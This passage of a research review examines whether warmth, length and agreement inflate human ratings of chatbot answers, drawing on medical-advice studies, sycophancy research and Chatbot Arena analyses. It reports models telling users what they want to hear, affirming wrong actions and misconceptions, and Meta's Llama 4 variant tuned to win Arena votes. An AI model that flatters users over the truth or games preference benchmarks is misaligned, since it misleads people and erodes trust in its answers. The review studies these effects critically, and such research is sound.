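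Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, used 65 of the Reddit questions and their answers. Each of 1,454 American laypeople read one question and one answer, imagined being the patient, and rated the answer from 1 to 5. The researchers told some participants that a physician had written the answer and others that a chatbot had, regardless of who had actually written it.

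| Actual author | Author named to participants | Empathy | Quality | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Physician | 3.65 | 4.19 | 3.94 |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 3.30 | 3.94 | 3.58 |
| Physician | Physician | 2.58 | 3.22 | 3.12 |
| Physician | Chatbot | 2.33 | 3.10 | 2.76 |

The chatbot's answers scored about 0.9 points higher than the physicians' for quality and 0.8 higher for trust, averaged across groups of participants who were told different things about who wrote the answers. Ratings of empathy, quality and trust were positively correlated. A halo effect would produce this pattern, but so would answers that were better in several ways at once.

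The researchers had eleven assistants score each answer for specific features without knowing who had written it. The chatbot's answers did more to acknowledge patients' feelings and reassure them. However, the difference in medical information was larger (an effect size of 1.28 standard deviations) than the difference in acknowledging feelings (0.79). The largest difference was that the physicians' answers seemed rushed to the assistants far more often. These doctors were answering strangers on a public forum, for free and perhaps between other tasks, so their replies may not be typical of how they write to their own patients.

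*Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a 2026 review by Richter, Buszello and colleagues, covers ten studies published between 2023 and early 2025, which mostly tested versions of ChatGPT from that period. When the reviewers pooled four of the studies, answers involving AI scored about one standard deviation higher for empathy than those from physicians alone (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 1.60).

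The direction of this result is more certain than its size. The four studies' results varied substantially, and one study on inflammatory bowel disease found almost no gap in empathy (3.98 for ChatGPT and 3.95 for specialists, out of 5). The article is also inconsistent about which studies it pooled, listing Ayers's in its methods section and the bowel disease study in its results. More importantly, the reviewers pooled only empathy ratings, not ratings of competence, quality or trust, so the average can't show whether the more empathetic answers also seemed more competent.

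### What an "AI" label changes

People also judge the same text differently depending on who they think wrote it. Reis, Reis and Kunde (*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, 2024) showed 2,280 people identical answers to questions about quitting smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux. They attributed the answers to a physician, an AI, or a physician working with AI.

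In two experiments, participants rated advice as more reliable and more empathetic when they thought a physician alone had written it. The effects were small, at 0.28 standard deviations for reliability and 0.27 for empathy in the first experiment. Ratings were still lower when the label listed a physician alongside AI. In the second experiment, participants were also less willing to follow advice if they believed AI had been involved.

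The label didn't affect how easy people found the advice to understand. Reis and colleagues note that a general halo effect should have changed this rating too. But a halo may have more influence over qualities that readers can't check, which often include accuracy. Readers know whether they have understood a paragraph, but most can't tell whether advice on colonoscopy is reliable.

In Ruben's study, telling participants that a physician had written an answer raised its quality score by about 0.2 points, while replacing a physician's text with the chatbot's raised it by 0.9. The physician label had a larger effect on trust, raising it by nearly 0.4 points. People who rate answers for training generally know that a chatbot wrote both of the answers they compare, so a prejudice against AI would lower both scores and have little effect on which answer they prefer.

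### Can empathy and quality be separated from length?

Richter and colleagues report that the chatbot's answers in Ayers's study averaged 211 words and the physicians' 52. The warm honey answer is also longer than the plain one, with 31 words to the plain one's ten. Length alone could explain part of the chatbot's higher quality scores, as with the long explanations in Steyvers's study.

An invented example shows why comparing short, plain answers with long, warm ones can't settle this. Suppose that raters give the short, plain answers an average quality score of 3 and the long, warm ones a 4. At least three explanations would fit:

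| What affects the score | Short and plain | Short and warm | Long and plain | Long and warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only length | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Only warmth | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Both equally | 3 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4 |

The explanations differ only in the two middle columns, and a study in which doctors write short answers and chatbots write long ones has few answers that fit there. Adjusting statistically for length would help if the doctors had written enough long answers and the chatbot enough short ones. Ruben and colleagues didn't adjust for length or assess whether the answers were correct.

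Quality could also raise empathy scores, rather than empathy raising quality scores. A doctor who explains something fully may seem to care more, and in Kadambi's experiment a more competent chatbot did seem warmer. Ruben's team also found a hint of this in physicians' answers, which received higher empathy ratings when they were clearly structured and encouraged the patient to follow up, even after the researchers accounted for how much reassurance and emotional support the answers contained.

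In some studies, however, raters judged empathy and quality differently. In one that Richter and colleagues reviewed, ChatGPT scored higher than physicians for empathy when answering questions from autistic patients in China, but the physicians scored slightly higher for usefulness (3.54 against 3.40), and evaluators preferred the physicians' answers more often. In another study from the same review, 1,133 people with multiple sclerosis found ChatGPT's answers more empathetic than neurologists', but were no more satisfied with them. The difference in empathy was only 1.38 points on a scale from 10 to 50, which may have been too small to produce a noticeable halo effect.

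*Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* provides a similar case with newer models. Assessors judged the models' answers to health questions from Reddit on ten qualities, and were more likely to object to GPT-5's empathy than to Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The two models differed significantly on only one other quality, how well they cited references. If an overall impression had governed every score, GPT-5 should have scored worse on most of the other qualities too.

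Patients seem less able to judge empathy and usefulness separately when an answer contains a medical error. In *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?* (Armbruster, Bussmann and colleagues, 2024), patients and physicians rated answers to 100 questions from a German website. The patients gave ChatGPT 4.18 out of 5 for empathy and 4.04 for usefulness, compared with 2.70 and 2.98 for the human experts. The physicians judged a few of ChatGPT's answers potentially harmful, but the patients rated those highly too. They may have done so because the answers were warm, or because they didn't know enough about medicine to notice the problems.

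The experiments that deliberately varied warmth better isolate its effect. Kraft-Todd's participants all read the same script, so neither length nor medical content could explain why they found the empathic doctor more competent. Kadambi's chatbot was limited to eight sentences whether or not it was warm, but its replies could still differ in length and content. Warmth raised perceived competence by about 0.4 points in each experiment, on a five-point scale for the doctors and a seven-point scale for the chatbot. Ruben's participants compared answers that differed in both content and length, and they rated the chatbot's answers 0.9 points higher for quality on a five-point scale. Quality and competence are different measures, but we would expect this larger gap if much of the chatbot's advantage came from longer, fuller answers rather than from warmth alone.

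## Does a warm tone make people accept wrong answers?

Warmth makes a chatbot seem slightly more competent, but this affects accuracy only if it changes which answers people accept. In the most direct test, an experiment with 199 people, participants agreed with a warm chatbot more than with a neutral one when its answer was wrong. They also seemed to agree with it more when it was right, by almost the same amount. The experiment is therefore better evidence that warmth makes people more likely to agree than that it makes them worse at spotting errors, though it doesn't firmly establish either.

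### Why trust ratings can't settle it

Sorin and Klang (2026), in *Empathy Cuts Both Ways in Clinical AI*, illustrate the problem using an experiment by Zhang and colleagues on software that supports medical decisions. Two versions used the same prediction model, but one also sensed users' emotions and adapted its explanations to them. Participants found the adaptive version clearer, more reliable and more trustworthy than the basic one.

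Those ratings don't show whether the extra trust was deserved. A stressed clinician may understand a difficult explanation better if the software changes how it speaks, which would be a good reason to rely on it more. But the same manner could make wrong advice harder to reject. Sorin and Klang want researchers to give people correct and wrong advice, each in both empathic and neutral language with the same clinical content, and record what people decide and understand.

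For the honey question, this means writing four answers: plain and correct, warm and correct, plain and wrong, and warm and wrong. The invented percentages below show what share of parents might accept each answer under three theories of what warmth does.

| Effect of warmth | Plain, correct | Warm, correct | Plain, wrong | Warm, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps people understand | 70% | 80% | 40% | 30% |
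| Makes people readier to agree | 70% | 80% | 40% | 50% |
| Makes errors harder to notice | 70% | 70% | 40% | 50% |

An experiment with only correct answers couldn't distinguish the first theory from the second, and one with only wrong answers couldn't distinguish the second from the third. Sorin and Klang say that existing studies give reason to test whether empathy makes people accept wrong clinical advice, but don't prove that it does.

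### Varying tone and correctness together

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, ran an experiment close to this design, but with general knowledge questions rather than medical ones. They recruited people online and gave them six multiple-choice questions, each with four options and a chatbot's answer beside it. For each participant, the chatbot was right on three randomly chosen questions and wrong on the other three.

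The researchers chose questions that chatbots often get wrong because online sources conflict or because a detail is easy to overlook. One question was which non-primate animals first showed they could recognise themselves in a mirror. The correct answer was bottlenose dolphins, but the wrong version of the chatbot's answer was Asian elephants, which passed a similar test five years later and became more famous for it.

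The researchers generated a neutral answer with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and had a warm version of the chatbot rewrite it. Every warm answer opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and emotional words, and closed with an offer to explore the topic further. Each participant saw only one style. Rewriting the same answer kept the factual content much more constant than comparing doctors with chatbots does, although the opening and closing lines probably made the warm answers a little longer. The warmth consisted of friendliness and a mild compliment, but not agreement with the participant, who hadn't yet given an opinion.

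Participants could question the chatbot further, press a button that opened a Google search, or use any other source. With their consent, a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. They then chose an answer, which counted as agreement if it matched the chatbot's first answer.

The table shows how many times warmth multiplied the odds of each outcome, so a figure of 1 would mean that warmth made no difference. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.

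| Outcome | Chatbot's first answer | Effect of warmth (log-odds) | Odds multiplied by | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant agreed with it | Wrong | 0.72 | 2.1 | .030 |
| Participant agreed with it | Correct | 0.66 | 1.9 | .057 |
| Participant agreed with it | Either | 0.47 | 1.6 | .077 |
| Participant answered correctly | Wrong | −0.29 | 0.7 | .347 |
| Participant answered correctly | Either | 0.18 | 1.2 | .225 |

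(The third figure for agreement can be lower than the first two because each row comes from a separate statistical model.)

A warm tone roughly doubled the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer. Someone with a 40% chance of agreeing with the neutral chatbot's mistake would have about a 58% chance if the chatbot were warm. Based on the estimate's standard error, the true multiplier could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1 to 3.9.

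People agreed with more wrong answers without becoming significantly less accurate, partly because each question had three wrong options and the chatbot endorsed only one of them. Suppose that 100 people see a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot, and 40 choose the correct option, 40 choose the chatbot's and 20 choose one of the other two. If the warm chatbot attracts ten of those last 20, who would have been wrong anyway, agreement rises to 50 while the number of correct answers stays at 40.

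But the experiment may have been too small to detect a drop in accuracy. The estimated effect was a drop, though the uncertainty range runs from a fall in the odds of more than half to a modest rise. The experiment therefore doesn't show that warmth leaves accuracy unharmed.

### Missing errors or agreeing more often

Yazan and colleagues emphasise that warmth had a significant effect only when the chatbot was wrong. They suggest that participants became unsure when they found other sources contradicting the chatbot, and that its warmth then nudged them to trust it without their noticing.

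However, these results don't show that warmth increases agreement with wrong answers more than with correct ones. The effects were 0.72 for wrong answers and 0.66 for correct ones, and the difference of 0.06 is tiny compared with their standard errors of 0.33 and 0.35. The p-value was just below the conventional threshold of .05 for wrong answers and just above it for correct ones, but the researchers didn't test whether the two effects differed from each other. As they stand, the results look most like the second row of the table about honey, in which warmth makes people readier to agree whether or not the answer is true.

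If that is right, the harm warmth does depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. Suppose warmth makes people accept an extra ten in every hundred correct answers and an extra ten in every hundred wrong ones. With 1,000 answers from a chatbot that is right 95% of the time, people would accept 95 more correct answers and five more wrong ones. If the chatbot were right only half the time, as in this experiment, they would accept 50 more of each. Five extra errors could still do more harm than 95 extra correct answers do good, for example if following one of them poisoned a baby.

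The distinction between the theories matters less when someone is comparing two answers. If one answer is warm and wrong and the other is plain and correct, a general readiness to agree with warm answers favours the wrong one, as would a failure to notice the error.

A confident tone may work differently from a warm one. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) describes an experiment in which people read a model's step-by-step reasoning, some of which contained errors. The researchers reworded sound and flawed reasoning in the same ways. Confident wording cut the odds of detecting an error by nearly 40% (a 0.49 drop in log-odds), but had no significant effect on how much people agreed with the model or trusted it. The drop in detection is consistent with Hosking's finding that crowdworkers reported few of the errors in assertive text.

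So people missed more errors when the wording was confident but didn't agree more overall, whereas Yazan's participants agreed more when the chatbot was warm. The experiments measured different things, though. Yazan and colleagues recorded which option people chose and didn't ask whether they had noticed a mistake. Someone who suspects an error may still go along with the chatbot because they can't find a better answer.

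### How firm is one significant result?

Yazan and colleagues predicted that warmth would increase agreement. The most direct test, which combined correct and wrong answers, wasn't significant (p = .077). They call the hypothesis partially accepted because of the result for wrong answers alone.

They report nine statistical models that include the chatbot's warmth, covering agreement, accuracy and whether people checked other sources. Warmth was significant in one, with a p-value of .030. If warmth had no effect and the nine tests were independent, the chance of at least one result below .05 would be 37%. The tests share data, so the actual chance is lower, but the result would not be significant after a standard correction for even two tests.

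Another problem is that the statistical models control for how much participants trusted chatbots. Yazan and colleagues treat this trust as an attitude people brought with them, but they measured it at the end, after participants had spent six questions with a warm or neutral chatbot. If the warm chatbot raised people's trust, controlling for trust would remove part of the effect the experiment was meant to measure. The models also control for participants' confidence and how hard they thought each question was for the chatbot, and the chatbot's tone could have influenced both. Adjusting for such variables can distort an estimate in either direction.

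Some of the wrong answers were only slightly wrong. When asked in what year a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right, the chatbot gave 2009, for France, as its correct answer and 2000, for Estonia, as its wrong one. Yazan and colleagues explain that Estonia established a legal basis for internet access in 2000 but didn't frame it as a basic human right, and concede that Estonia would be correct on a slightly different reading. Agreeing with that answer is a minor error of judgment, and with only six questions, one or two like this could affect the results.

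The neutral chatbot was also fairly friendly. Participants rated its warmth at 4.78 out of 7, compared with 5.66 for the warm chatbot. In Kadambi's experiment, going from medium to maximal warmth hardly changed trust, so a doubling of the odds here is rather surprising. A curt chatbot might have been a better comparison.

The study's design could have hidden an effect. The researchers excluded people who agreed with the chatbot on all six questions and finished in under five minutes. This removes participants who weren't trying, but it may also remove those most willing to believe a chatbot. Earlier evidence is mixed. Xiao and colleagues, whom Yazan and colleagues cite, found in 2024 that warmth didn't make people more accepting of chatbots, though it did lower their sense of risk.

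### The cheerful financial adviser

Yazan and colleagues also cite an experiment on financial advice. The data support only part of its authors' summary, which is that people preferred and trusted a more outgoing adviser even though it gave worse guidance.

Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, asked participants to play an investor described in a short text, such as someone who wanted stable returns and regular dividends. A chatbot built on Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B model interviewed them about their preferences, then discussed four companies with them. Participants ranked the companies by how much they wanted to invest in each, and the researchers compared their rankings with one based on a financial expert's scores.

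Thirty-one people provided usable data, and each tried two advisers. The researchers instructed one adviser to be extroverted, agreeable and open, and the other to be conscientious but anxious and reserved. People's rankings of four companies had an average correlation with the expert's of 0.12 after they talked to the extroverted adviser and 0.26 after they talked to the conscientious one (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship). Both figures are low, and Takayanagi and colleagues report no test of whether the difference could be due to chance. With only four companies, swapping two adjacent companies in a ranking can change one person's correlation by 0.2.

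Participants were more willing to use the extroverted adviser than the conscientious one (5.46 against 4.89 out of 7, p = .005). To measure trust, they were asked whether they felt content relying on each adviser, and overall they scored the two almost the same (5.15 and 5.04, p = .600). Trust differed significantly only among participants whose preferences both advisers had mostly understood, who gave the extroverted one 5.24 and the conscientious one 4.71 (p = .034). The averages are consistent with this group having just 17 people. Participants rated the two advisers' knowledge of the stocks about equally.

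The advisers also differed in more than tone. The researchers found that the extroverted adviser emphasized the attractions of an investment and overlooked serious drawbacks, while the conscientious one was more balanced. Hearing less about the risks may have led people to rank the companies badly, regardless of the adviser's tone. More than a fifth of participants also called the extroverted adviser clear, assertive and cheerful and thought the other less confident, so confidence could explain some of the extroverted adviser's appeal. The experiment is more relevant to whether making a model warmer changes what it tells people than to whether people accept the same mistake more readily in a warm tone.

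The other half of the study is better evidence that people can't tell good advice from bad. Another 29 participants tried one adviser that used their stated preferences and one that ignored them. Their rankings of the companies correlated more closely with the expert's when they used the first adviser (0.31 against 0.11). Yet they gave the two advisers the same score for knowledge of the stocks (5.69) and nearly the same for understanding their needs (5.72 and 5.76). Only their ratings of how well the adviser provided financial knowledge differed significantly. In sessions where the first adviser had misunderstood most of a participant's preferences, the correlation fell to −0.23, so people tended to favour the less suitable companies.

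### Does checking protect people?

Tone would matter less if people checked what a chatbot told them. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested whether they do. They told 477 people they were helping to try out a new AI health assistant, and each person sent it one question from a prepared list. The assistant replied with misinformation, some of it absurd. One false claim was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*).

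Digital Trends' *AI chatbots can mislead you, but a simple habit can help you* describes a study in which some participants got a highly conversational assistant that made small talk, remembered details and typed its replies out gradually. The other version gave instant, impersonal answers. People found the false information more credible when it came from the conversational version.

Conversational style overlaps with warmth but isn't the same. Gradual typing, for instance, may make software seem more human without making it seem kind. More importantly, everyone in this experiment received false information, so the experiment can't show whether the conversational style made people worse at telling true claims from false ones or would have raised their trust in true claims equally. People also rated how credible the information was but didn't have to act on it, for example by choosing between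 ginger and chemotherapy.

Liao and Sundar attribute the extra trust to a weakening of the "negative machine heuristic", the assumption that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgments or detect emotions. In an earlier conference summary of what appears to be the same experiment, they attributed it instead to the conversational style strengthening people's sense that another person was present. Both explanations could be true, but the change suggests that the reason for the effect is less certain than the effect.

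The researchers also divided participants by the help they got with checking. One group had none, and a second saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. A third had to press a button to check the information before continuing, and a fourth could press it if they wished. The warning icon alone wasn't enough. As McVerry reports, trust fell only among people who pressed a button, and nearly half of those who had the choice did so. (Digital Trends puts it at exactly half.)

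People who choose to check a claim may have been suspicious of it already, so comparing them with people who didn't check may exaggerate the button's effect. The compulsory button gives a fairer test because the researchers decided who had to press it, but users would probably find that version the most annoying in a real product. Because every claim in the experiment was false, any tool that made people more suspicious would have looked helpful.

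Yazan and colleagues found a similar split without any special tool. On any given question, a little over half of their participants opened at least one website that wasn't an AI source. Mostly the same people did so each time. Of the 199 participants, 82 checked such sites for all six questions and 63 never did. Neither the chatbot's accuracy nor its warmth had a significant effect on who checked. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to look elsewhere. So if warmth makes people agree more, it probably doesn't do so by stopping them from checking.

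Hardly any participants thought warmth affected them. When the researchers asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, only seven mentioned its tone. Four gave it as a reason for distrust, including one who noted that the chatbot was often wrong despite being so cheerful, and three gave it as a reason for trust.

Checking didn't reliably lead people to the right answer either. Participants who opened more ordinary websites were no more accurate, perhaps because websites disagree on these questions. Those who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate, but they were no more likely to be right on questions where they used these tools more than usual. People who consult a second chatbot may therefore just be more accurate to begin with.

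## Do raters choose the agreeable answer over the correct one?

Yazan's participants saw one answer at a time, but developers mostly ask raters to choose between answers. When one answer persuasively agrees with a user's mistake and the other explains why it is wrong, people usually choose the correction, though less reliably when the mistake is hard to spot. Large collections of past choices show a slight preference for agreeable answers, but much of that preference comes from cases where the user was right.

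### What the chosen answers had in common

The best-known evidence comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five chatbots of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, and found that all of them tended to tell users what they seemed to want to hear. When users suggested a wrong answer, even while saying they were really not sure, accuracy fell by up to 27%. To find out whether raters had encouraged this, Sharma, Tong and colleagues examined the choices Anthropic's crowdworkers had made for its 2022 assistant.

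In one study, GPT-4 compared 15,000 pairs of replies on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful, more empathetic or more in agreement with the user. Logistic regression was then used to estimate how much each feature changed the chance that raters would choose a reply when the other features were equal. Matching the user's beliefs had the largest effect, followed by sounding authoritative, empathy, relevance and truthfulness. Friendliness came sixteenth.

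The effect was smaller than the ranking suggests. No feature changed a reply's chances by more than about six percentage points, so a reply that matched the user's beliefs would win roughly 56% of the time against one that was otherwise equal. If the belief was false, the reply's lower truthfulness would reduce that advantage. The ranking also varied, with authoritativeness coming first in some of the researchers' checks.

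The method may also have made agreement look more important than truth. The figure for matching beliefs combines two features (the user's stated and implied beliefs), while truthfulness was a single feature. GPT-4 could tell whether a reply agreed with the user by reading the conversation, but it could judge truthfulness only if it knew the subject. Mistakes in its truthfulness labels would usually make truth seem to matter less to raters than it did. The question about agreement also covered users' preferences. If somebody asks for a recipe without meat, a reply that offers one matches their preferences better, but choosing it doesn't reward flattery.

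### Corrections against persuasive falsehoods

To see what people do when agreement and truth conflict, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for the chatbot's opinion. In one prompt, the user thinks the sun looks yellow from space. The sycophantic answer is that the user is right, and that the sun looks white in NASA's photographs only because of special camera filters. The correct answer is that the yellow colour is an illusion caused by the atmosphere, which scatters blue light more than other colours.

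Five crowdworkers judged each pair of answers, under instructions not to look anything up. They tended to prefer the correct answer, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. (The reward model used to train Claude 2 had a similar weakness, preferring the sycophantic answer 45% of the time on the hardest ones.)

The crowdworkers were judging answers to someone else's misconception, so those who chose the sycophantic answer may have believed it rather than enjoyed being told they were right. The result is therefore better evidence that non-experts miss persuasive errors than that they like agreement. Raters who shared the user's belief, or had stated it themselves, might have been harder to persuade with a correction.

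The falsehoods were also unusually persuasive. The researchers told a model to write subtly deceptive paragraphs, generated 4,096 for each misconception and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. They describe no such selection for the correct answers. They chose persuasive falsehoods to see how raters would cope with a highly capable but sycophantic model, but this means the crowdworkers probably faced a harder choice than raters usually did in 2023.

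Some of the hardest "misconceptions" may be true. Sharma and colleagues ranked difficulty by the probability Claude 2 gave of each claim being true, and the hardest group includes the claims that vegan diets can prevent chronic disease and that learning music helps boost your thinking. They checked the list but accept that some of the claims may be true. A rater who preferred the answer in favour of vegan diets could have had good reasons, so the drop in reliability may partly reflect true claims being labelled as misconceptions. Claude 2 also gave about three-quarters of the claims less than a 1% chance of being true, so the first six of the eight difficulty levels barely differed by this measure.

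### When the user deserves agreement

Agreeing with a user is appropriate when the user is right, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examines both whether raters choose agreeable answers and whether the user was right. The team worked at Meta, which has an interest in the findings because it trains chatbots.

The researchers examined Anthropic's 2022 data, votes from Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, a dataset in which annotators from five countries choose among four answers. They used Google's Gemini 3 Flash, a language model, to assess whether each claim a user made was valid and to score the answers on a seven-step scale, from strongly challenging the user to explicitly validating them. In one check, this grading method matched the majority verdict of three of the researchers on 92% of 299 examples.

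The last column below is calculated from the others. It shows how often the more agreeable answer won when the two differed.

| Dataset | Chosen answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Chosen answer less agreeable | More agreeable answer won, excluding ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2022 | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

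Bhattacharjee and colleagues call this preference weak and say it undermines the simple story that raters teach models to flatter. But 59% is no smaller than the effect Sharma's team found in the same Anthropic data and described as one of the strongest predictors of what people chose. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because Sharma's regression controlled for other features and the newer study used raw counts, but the two teams differ more in emphasis than in results. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also cite a separate analysis of four datasets, which found slightly more sycophancy in preferred answers than in rejected ones.

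The breakdown by type of claim is more informative. Each figure below is the percentage of comparisons in which raters chose the more agreeable answer, minus the percentage in which they chose the less agreeable one.

| User's claim | Anthropic, 2022 | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about facts | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
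| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Unsupported, about the user's own qualities | too few cases | too few cases | −7.7 |

The first row is reassuring, since raters who favour agreement with valid facts are favouring correct answers. The fourth row is worrying for Chatbot Arena, whose voters favoured validation even more strongly when the user's claim was invalid. Community Alignment's annotators leaned slightly against validation in that case, most clearly when users made unsupported claims about themselves. This is some of the best evidence that raters can mark down flattery.

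The negative figures are small, though. The study reports any category with more than 100 comparisons, and chance alone could move the figure for a category near that size by several points. None of the categories it highlights covers false claims about facts, which would be the closest match to the honey example.

The three groups of raters also responded differently to higher stakes. As the stakes rose from low to high, the lean towards agreement grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points on Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in Anthropic's data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the instructions and setting matter. Somebody voting on a public website may pick whatever they like, while an annotator in a study about values may think harder about what a good answer would be. But the datasets also contain different questions and answers, so it's unclear how much of the difference comes from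 the raters.

### Advice about personal conflicts

Chatbot Arena's voters leaned most towards agreement on moral and personal questions. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) examines such questions and reports that the 11 models tested affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

That figure combines results from three sets of material. On general advice questions, people affirmed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48% higher. The second set was 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, limited to posts where forum users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of these. The third set described harmful actions, including forging a supervisor's signature, and the models endorsed 47% of them.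 The combined figure seems to be in percentage points, since it matches the average of these three results and a percentage increase can't be calculated for the forum posts, where the human rate was zero.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the forum and read a single reply, which either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or candid. The table shows how much higher or lower participants' answers were on seven-point scales when the reply or chatbot was sycophantic.

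| Participants' answers | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| I was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| I would try to repair things | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| The response was high quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| I trust the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| I would come back for advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

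People rated the sycophantic responses higher, and afterwards were surer of themselves and less willing to apologise or make amends. Training a chatbot on these ratings would reward it for taking the user's side. Participants often called the sycophantic chatbot "objective", "fair" or "honest", so they don't seem to have thought they were choosing flattery over truth. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes similar results from another study, in which people trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased.

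However, this is evidence about agreement, not accuracy. No research can settle whether somebody should apologise to their sister for missing her wedding in the way that medical research can settle whether honey is safe for a baby. The answer depends on what the two of them said and did, most of which a chatbot isn't told, and on what they think siblings owe each other. The forum's verdict is useful because it shows what many strangers thought, but they could be mistaken. For the real conflicts, the researchers had no outside verdict, so some of the people who became more convinced that they were right may have been right.

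Cheng and colleagues also compared approval only with disapproval. They didn't include a neutral adviser, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval, so we can't tell whether participants rewarded support or punished criticism. Each person saw only one version, so nobody had to choose between a supportive reply and a critical one. Seeing both might have made some people suspicious of the supportive reply, or made the critical one seem harsher.

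A friendly tone mattered much less than taking the user's side. The first experiment also varied whether the reply was warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like. Tone had no significant effect on how participants judged the dispute, how they rated the reply's quality or whether they would use the chatbot again. Siding with the user raised trust in the chatbot's integrity less when the reply was warm, which was the only significant result involving tone. That result barely reached significance, but it resembles Sun and Wang's finding that a chatbot seemed less sincere when it both complimented users and agreed with them.

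### What Chatbot Arena voters reward

Tone seems to matter more on Chatbot Arena, which has enough votes to estimate the influence of style. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, 2024) tried to separate the content of answers from their presentation.

The site gives each model a strength score, and the difference between two models' scores determines how likely one is to beat the other. The researchers added a term for style:

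P(A beats B) = σ(a − b + g × z)

Here, *a* and *b* are the two models' strengths, *z* is the difference in some feature of style, *g* is how strongly voters respond to that feature, and σ is a function that turns the total into a probability. For length, *z* is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their combined length. A gap of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) therefore gives a *z* of 0.02 when the answers are 520 and 500 tokens long, but 0.33 when they are 40 and 20.

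Length had a far larger effect than headings, bold text or lists. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose substantially. But Li and colleagues warn that longer answers may be better, for example because they work through a problem step by step. In that case, the adjustment discounts some real quality along with the padding.

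LMArena, the organisation behind the site (now called Arena), later extended the method to emojis and tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (2025). A language model sorted answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Arena reports that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every tone except negative. Even very negative answers beat them 54% of the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them for fun.

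The 64% is a simple win rate, so it may overstate the effect of tone. Better models may also be more cheerful, and a cheerful tone is sometimes part of what the user wants, as in a birthday poem. But tone still mattered after the analysis controlled for model strength, answer length and formatting. Claude 3.7 rose and Grok-3 fell in the adjusted ranking.

These votes don't record whether the answers were correct. A cheerful answer might have won because of its tone or because it was correct, and some questions may have had no correct answer. The analyses therefore show that voters like long, cheerful answers, but not how often they choose a cheerful wrong answer over a plain correct one.

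### A version of Llama built to win votes

In April 2025, Meta rose to second place in the ranking with a model that catered to these tastes. Its announcement of Llama 4 Maverick, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, advertised a score of 1417 on the site for an "experimental chat version". This version ranked behind only Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Meta had released a different one to the public, as *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* points out.

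In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena complained that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised "to optimize for human preference". LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's contests so that people could judge for themselves. According to The Decoder (2025), the model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, and often used emoticons. LMArena then tested the public version, which did worse than several older models, including GPT-4o.

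Meta said that it experiments with many versions of its models. In Meta's defence, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the benchmark site didn't specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name.

The two versions may have differed in more than style, so the gap between them doesn't measure exactly how much style affected the votes. But the experimental version also fell in the ranking when Arena adjusted for style, tone and emojis, which suggests presentation explains part of its success. The votes don't show whether the longer, more cheerful answers were less accurate.

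### When preferring warmth is reasonable

People can reasonably prefer a warm answer. In a presentation about Chatbot Arena, Chiang and colleagues call human satisfaction the ultimate measure of a model, and on that view a pleasant manner is part of what makes an answer good. If a plain answer and a warm one both correctly advise against giving a baby honey, a rater who chooses the warm one loses no accuracy, and a tired parent may be glad of the sympathy. A longer answer may also deserve to win if it explains why honey is dangerous.

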